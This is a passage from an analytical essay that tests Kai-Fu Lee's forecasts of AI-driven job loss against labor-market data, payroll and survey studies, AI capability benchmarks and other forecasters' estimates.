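A job that moves from Ohio to Manila is a loss in the American figures but not in a forecast about the world's jobs, so the American decline may overstate how many such workers AI has displaced worldwide. Growth in the Philippines does not show whether these jobs have declined worldwide, since one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. The part of the American decline that offshoring does not explain could be due to chatbots or to a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic.

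### Shops and restaurants

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that Amazon Go was "the ultimate autonomous store". These shops use cameras and sensors to record what customers pick up, and charge them as they leave. He expected fast food to become automated too, with no cooks or cashiers, and said Sinovation was funding a company to do it.

The shops did not catch on. Amazon removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that it would close the Go shops too, though it still sells the technology to places such as stadiums and airports.

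The number of cashiers fell by 546,000 between 2018 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the continuing decline to self-checkout and online sales. Self-checkout needs no AI and mostly shifts the cashier's work to the customer. Online shopping is closer to Lee's ground-up disruption, because online sellers need no cashiers and take business from shops that do, but they still need many other workers. Employers added about 780,000 stockers and order fillers over the same period, many of them in warehouses, while the number of retail salespeople fell by about 550,000.

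Restaurants have moved in nearly the opposite direction from Lee's forecast. Employment of cooks rose by 10 percent overall, and of fast food cooks by more than 30 percent. In 2020, Zume, a Californian start-up with money from SoftBank, gave up making pizza with robots. Employment of waiters fell, and the pandemic is the most likely cause. It closed dining rooms and got many customers used to takeaway, which needs a cook but no waiter. Takeaway also leaves fewer plates to wash, which may be why there are slightly fewer dishwashers.

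### The order he expected

In the same talk, Lee described AI as arriving in four waves. Internet companies came first, and by 2018 they were already using it to choose advertisements and news. Banks, insurers and hospitals would follow by applying it to the data they held. Systems that see and hear would come third and run automated shops and fast food restaurants. Machines that move and handle things would come last, including assembly lines, dishwashers, fruit pickers and vehicles. Loan officers should therefore have been displaced first, then cashiers and cooks, and finally factory workers and drivers.

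The American figures broadly fit Lee's forecasts. Assemblers and dishwashers have lost few jobs, truck drivers have gained many, and the heavier losses are in telephone work, loan processing and shops. Receptionists, whom Lee also named, are down by 13 percent. Cooks are the clear exception. Cashiers are roughly where Lee's order would put them, but because of self-checkout and online shopping. He had expected cameras to replace them, but Amazon was removing those cameras from its supermarkets.

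## Lee's later claims and the employment evidence since ChatGPT

In March 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune* asked Lee at a forum in Hong Kong whether AI would still displace half of all jobs by 2027. Lee called the forecast "uncannily accurate", Ma reports. He said that critics had found him too aggressive between 2017 and 2019 and that he had been a little nervous himself, but that generative AI had put everybody "on the bandwagon". He added that white-collar jobs would probably disappear faster than blue-collar ones.

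Lee's evidence was that other people had come to share his view of the pace, and he gave no count of lost jobs. If jobs had disappeared at a steady rate from his Columbia speech in May 2017 to his deadline in May 2027, about a third of all jobs would have been gone when he spoke in Hong Kong, but actual losses were far smaller.

On 2 December 2026, in a recorded interview for a *Fortune* conference in Macau, Lee said that "right now, 40% would be a very conservative estimate". He said the real number would be larger because large language models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) had come faster than he predicted. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, quotes no new figure or date. The verbs "take" and "displace" are Ganglani's, so it is unclear whether Lee meant jobs that AI would displace or jobs that it could displace.

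The statement is less of an escalation than it sounds, because anyone who believed in 2024 that half of all jobs would disappear by 2027 must already have thought that an estimate of 40 percent by 2034 was too low.

### The same forecast for different reasons

Before CBS broadcast its interview in January 2019, Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI could not do strategic work, such as diplomacy or negotiating a trade war, because such work draws on many domains. He said it could not create either, because people had to set its goals: "It won't invent a new drug." He assumed that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, but said this assumption "may very well be wrong".

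Language models are a product of deep learning, so Lee was right on the narrowest reading, but they are not confined to one domain. He had once listed strategy as safe, but in December 2026 he described the work most at risk as "pretty much left brain things", meaning analysis, brainstorming and strategy, along with "a lot of execution".

Lee has kept part of his earlier view of creativity. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports him saying in August that AI has no "right brain" and could never have come up with the iPhone or reusable rockets on its own. He still recommends work that depends on trust and care. He also said physical jobs offer plenty of opportunity because robots are far behind AI models, and he preferred jobs in unpredictable places, such as plumbing, to assembly-line work.

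This advice is hard to reconcile with a figure well above 40 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put American white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, about a fifth of the 155 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in May 2025. A broader definition would raise that share, but it is presumably lower in poorer countries, where more people work on farms. Even if AI took over every white-collar job, the total would be less than 40 percent of the world's jobs, unless robots catch up by 2034 or many service jobs are lost too.

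The change also weakens Lee's claim to foresight. He based his original total on PwC's estimate, which had put the least educated workers at most risk. If his 40 percent forecast comes true, it will be partly through the loss of jobs he had expected to survive.

### Displacement: the jobs that have gone

American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown take these figures from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. The report's researchers estimate that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would have produced, a gap equal to about 1 percent of all American jobs. They think employers are hiring less rather than dismissing people, and they caution that higher interest rates and a correction after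 heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, judged that the labor market as a whole looked stronger in October than two or three months earlier.

The best evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not necessarily mean that employment will fall, and in this sample it mostly hasn't. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed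 group.

Young workers are the exception. Since 2022, employment among those aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

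The effect is tiny compared with Lee's forecast. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, shows that workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022. Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations and AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1.5 percent of the total.

AI may well not have caused the entire gap. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation group were to be claiming benefits. The risk in exposed occupations started rising along with interest rates in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after the launch. When the researchers ignored interest rates, AI exposure seemed to do great harm after November 2022. That effect almost disappeared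 once they allowed for higher rates hitting exposed occupations harder.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good reply. The gap they found kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and rates do not explain why only the young fell behind. Unemployment insurance records also miss many people who never got a first job, because they often cannot claim it. Frank and colleagues recognised this and turned to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, and found that graduates from 2021 onward were already less likely than earlier classes to enter AI-exposed jobs. However, those profiles show job starts only up to December 2024, and the insurance records stop in October 2025.

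The two findings are compatible if interest rates caused most of the early declines in employment and AI caused some of the later ones. The Stanford lab's dashboard supports this explanation. With the fullest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

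Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT came out. Pay and hours changed so similarly in the two groups that the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall.

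That is a serious problem for the claim that AI caused the decline in the United States. However, the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The comparison could also miss employers that have not yet adopted AI but are holding off on hiring juniors because they expect it to do their work soon.

Two American papers from September 2026 reach different conclusions about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting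 those who wanted a job but were not looking. The results differ partly because the papers measured different outcomes. An accounting graduate who ends up working in a shop loses a good deal of pay but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, which would dilute an effect on the most exposed.

The Yale Budget Lab has looked for displacement in the mix of occupations, which should change unusually fast if AI is pushing people out of some jobs and into others. Fortune (2026) quoted the lab in February as finding "stability, not major disruption". The lab's October analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A loss of 20 percent of jobs would be obvious in the national mix, but a loss of 1 percent would be difficult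 to see, so Yale's result does not contradict the payroll data.

Freelancers felt the effects earlier, perhaps because a client can stop buying their work without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites British research that found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, especially of junior staff. None of these national studies covers China, although Lee's forecast covered the whole world.

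### Displaceability: what machines can do

Lee's forecast holds up much better as a claim about jobs that machines could do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took people about seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time.

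Longer projects were much harder. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take a person several days, and in March 2026 the best system matched the human standard on only 4.17 percent of them. That score is probably out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold between March and late November. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a tester can check, so the figure may not apply to a sales manager's work.

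None of these tests measures the share of jobs that machines could do. Tawil also cites an estimate that GPT-4, an earlier model, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers, given likely improvements in the software around it. That is close to Lee's number, but speeding up a worker's tasks is not the same as doing the job alone. The claim that machines will be able to do 40 percent of jobs by 2034 now looks quite plausible for office work, and possibly too cautious. Whether it holds for all jobs worldwide depends on how capable robots become.

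### Why the jobs remain

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI is now common in medical imaging, but radiologists are in short supply. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* explains that reading a scan is only one of a radiologist's tasks. The radiologist also checks the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is and signs the report.

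When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the number of workers an employer needs depends on demand for the work. Suppose ten analysts spend 60 percent of their time on work that AI can now do. Four analysts could produce the same output if the remaining tasks can be divided among them. If clients want two and a half times as much analysis at the new price, the employer still needs all ten. Among the Danish workers, 85 percent of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the time they saved on other job tasks.

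Errors also slow displacement. Tawil notes that if a model is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows where the errors are, a person may still have to check everything. Employers may also have no plans to replace people. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

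In Macau, Lee said AI has a "fatal flaw" because "it can't take accountability", so every important task needs a person who answers for it. That explains why some jobs will survive even if machines can do nearly all the work, but not how many jobs, since one person might supervise many AI workers.

### Two paths to 40 percent

How much today's small job losses count against Lee's forecast depends on the path he expected displacement to follow. If displacement rises in a straight line from zero in January 2019 to 40 percent in January 2034, it should be about 21 percent (40 × 8/15) in January 2027, after eight of the fifteen years. If it instead doubles every year and reaches 40 percent on the same date, it should be about 0.3 percent (40/2⁷) in January 2027, with seven doublings left.

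| January | Straight line | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| 2028 | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| 2029 | 26.7% | 1.3% |
| 2030 | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| 2031 | 32.0% | 5.0% |
| 2032 | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| 2033 | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| 2034 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The evidence rules out the straight-line path but not the doubling path, on which AI would so far have displaced fewer than half a million American jobs. The number of cashier jobs alone has fallen by more than that since 2018, mostly for reasons other than AI. If job losses are following the doubling path, they should become hard to overlook around 2030 or 2031.

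In July and August 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and asked whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said yes, and about 9 percent reported a promotion they linked to AI. The 3 percent figure is rough, because people often do not know why they lost a job and the question misses people who were never hired. But if it is right, the share would have to double only about every two years to reach 40 percent by 2034.

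That defense does not work for the 2027 forecast. If displacement were doubling every year and on course to reach half of all jobs in May 2027, it would already be about 40 percent in January 2027. No plausible growth path from today's figures would reach half of all jobs by May.

Displacement could still follow a path that would make the 2034 forecast correct, but the existence of such a path is not evidence that it will. AI capabilities have been doubling in much less than a year, but employers have to reorganise work before they can do without people. The Danish study suggests that employers have so far used AI mainly to change what their staff do.

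### What others now forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. This covers far fewer jobs than Lee's 40 percent, and even his upper figure for unemployment is no higher than the bottom of the range that a reviewer attributed to Lee's book. Like Lee, Amodei has a financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* reports a much lower estimate by researchers at MIT, that as few as 1 to 2 percent of workers might lose their positions to AI automation over 20 years. Their estimate predates the AI agents of 2026, and the payroll gap could already amount to about 1 percent if AI caused most of it.

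McKinsey's September 2026 forecast lies between these. According to Ganglani, McKinsey estimates that about 11 million American workers, or 7 percent, may need to change occupations by 2035. Lee's forecasts are better compared with the 36 million jobs, about 23 percent, that McKinsey expects to be displaced over the same period. McKinsey also expects the economy to create 41 million jobs, so total employment would still grow. However, only about one in seven displaced workers would have a smooth path to a new job, which supports Lee's earlier worry that a 45-year-old loan officer cannot easily start again.

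In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel about capability, specifically when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. This is a much higher bar than Lee's, because a machine could do 40 percent of jobs without beating the best professionals at any of them. A panelist who chose 2050 could therefore still agree with Lee about what will be displaceable in 2034.
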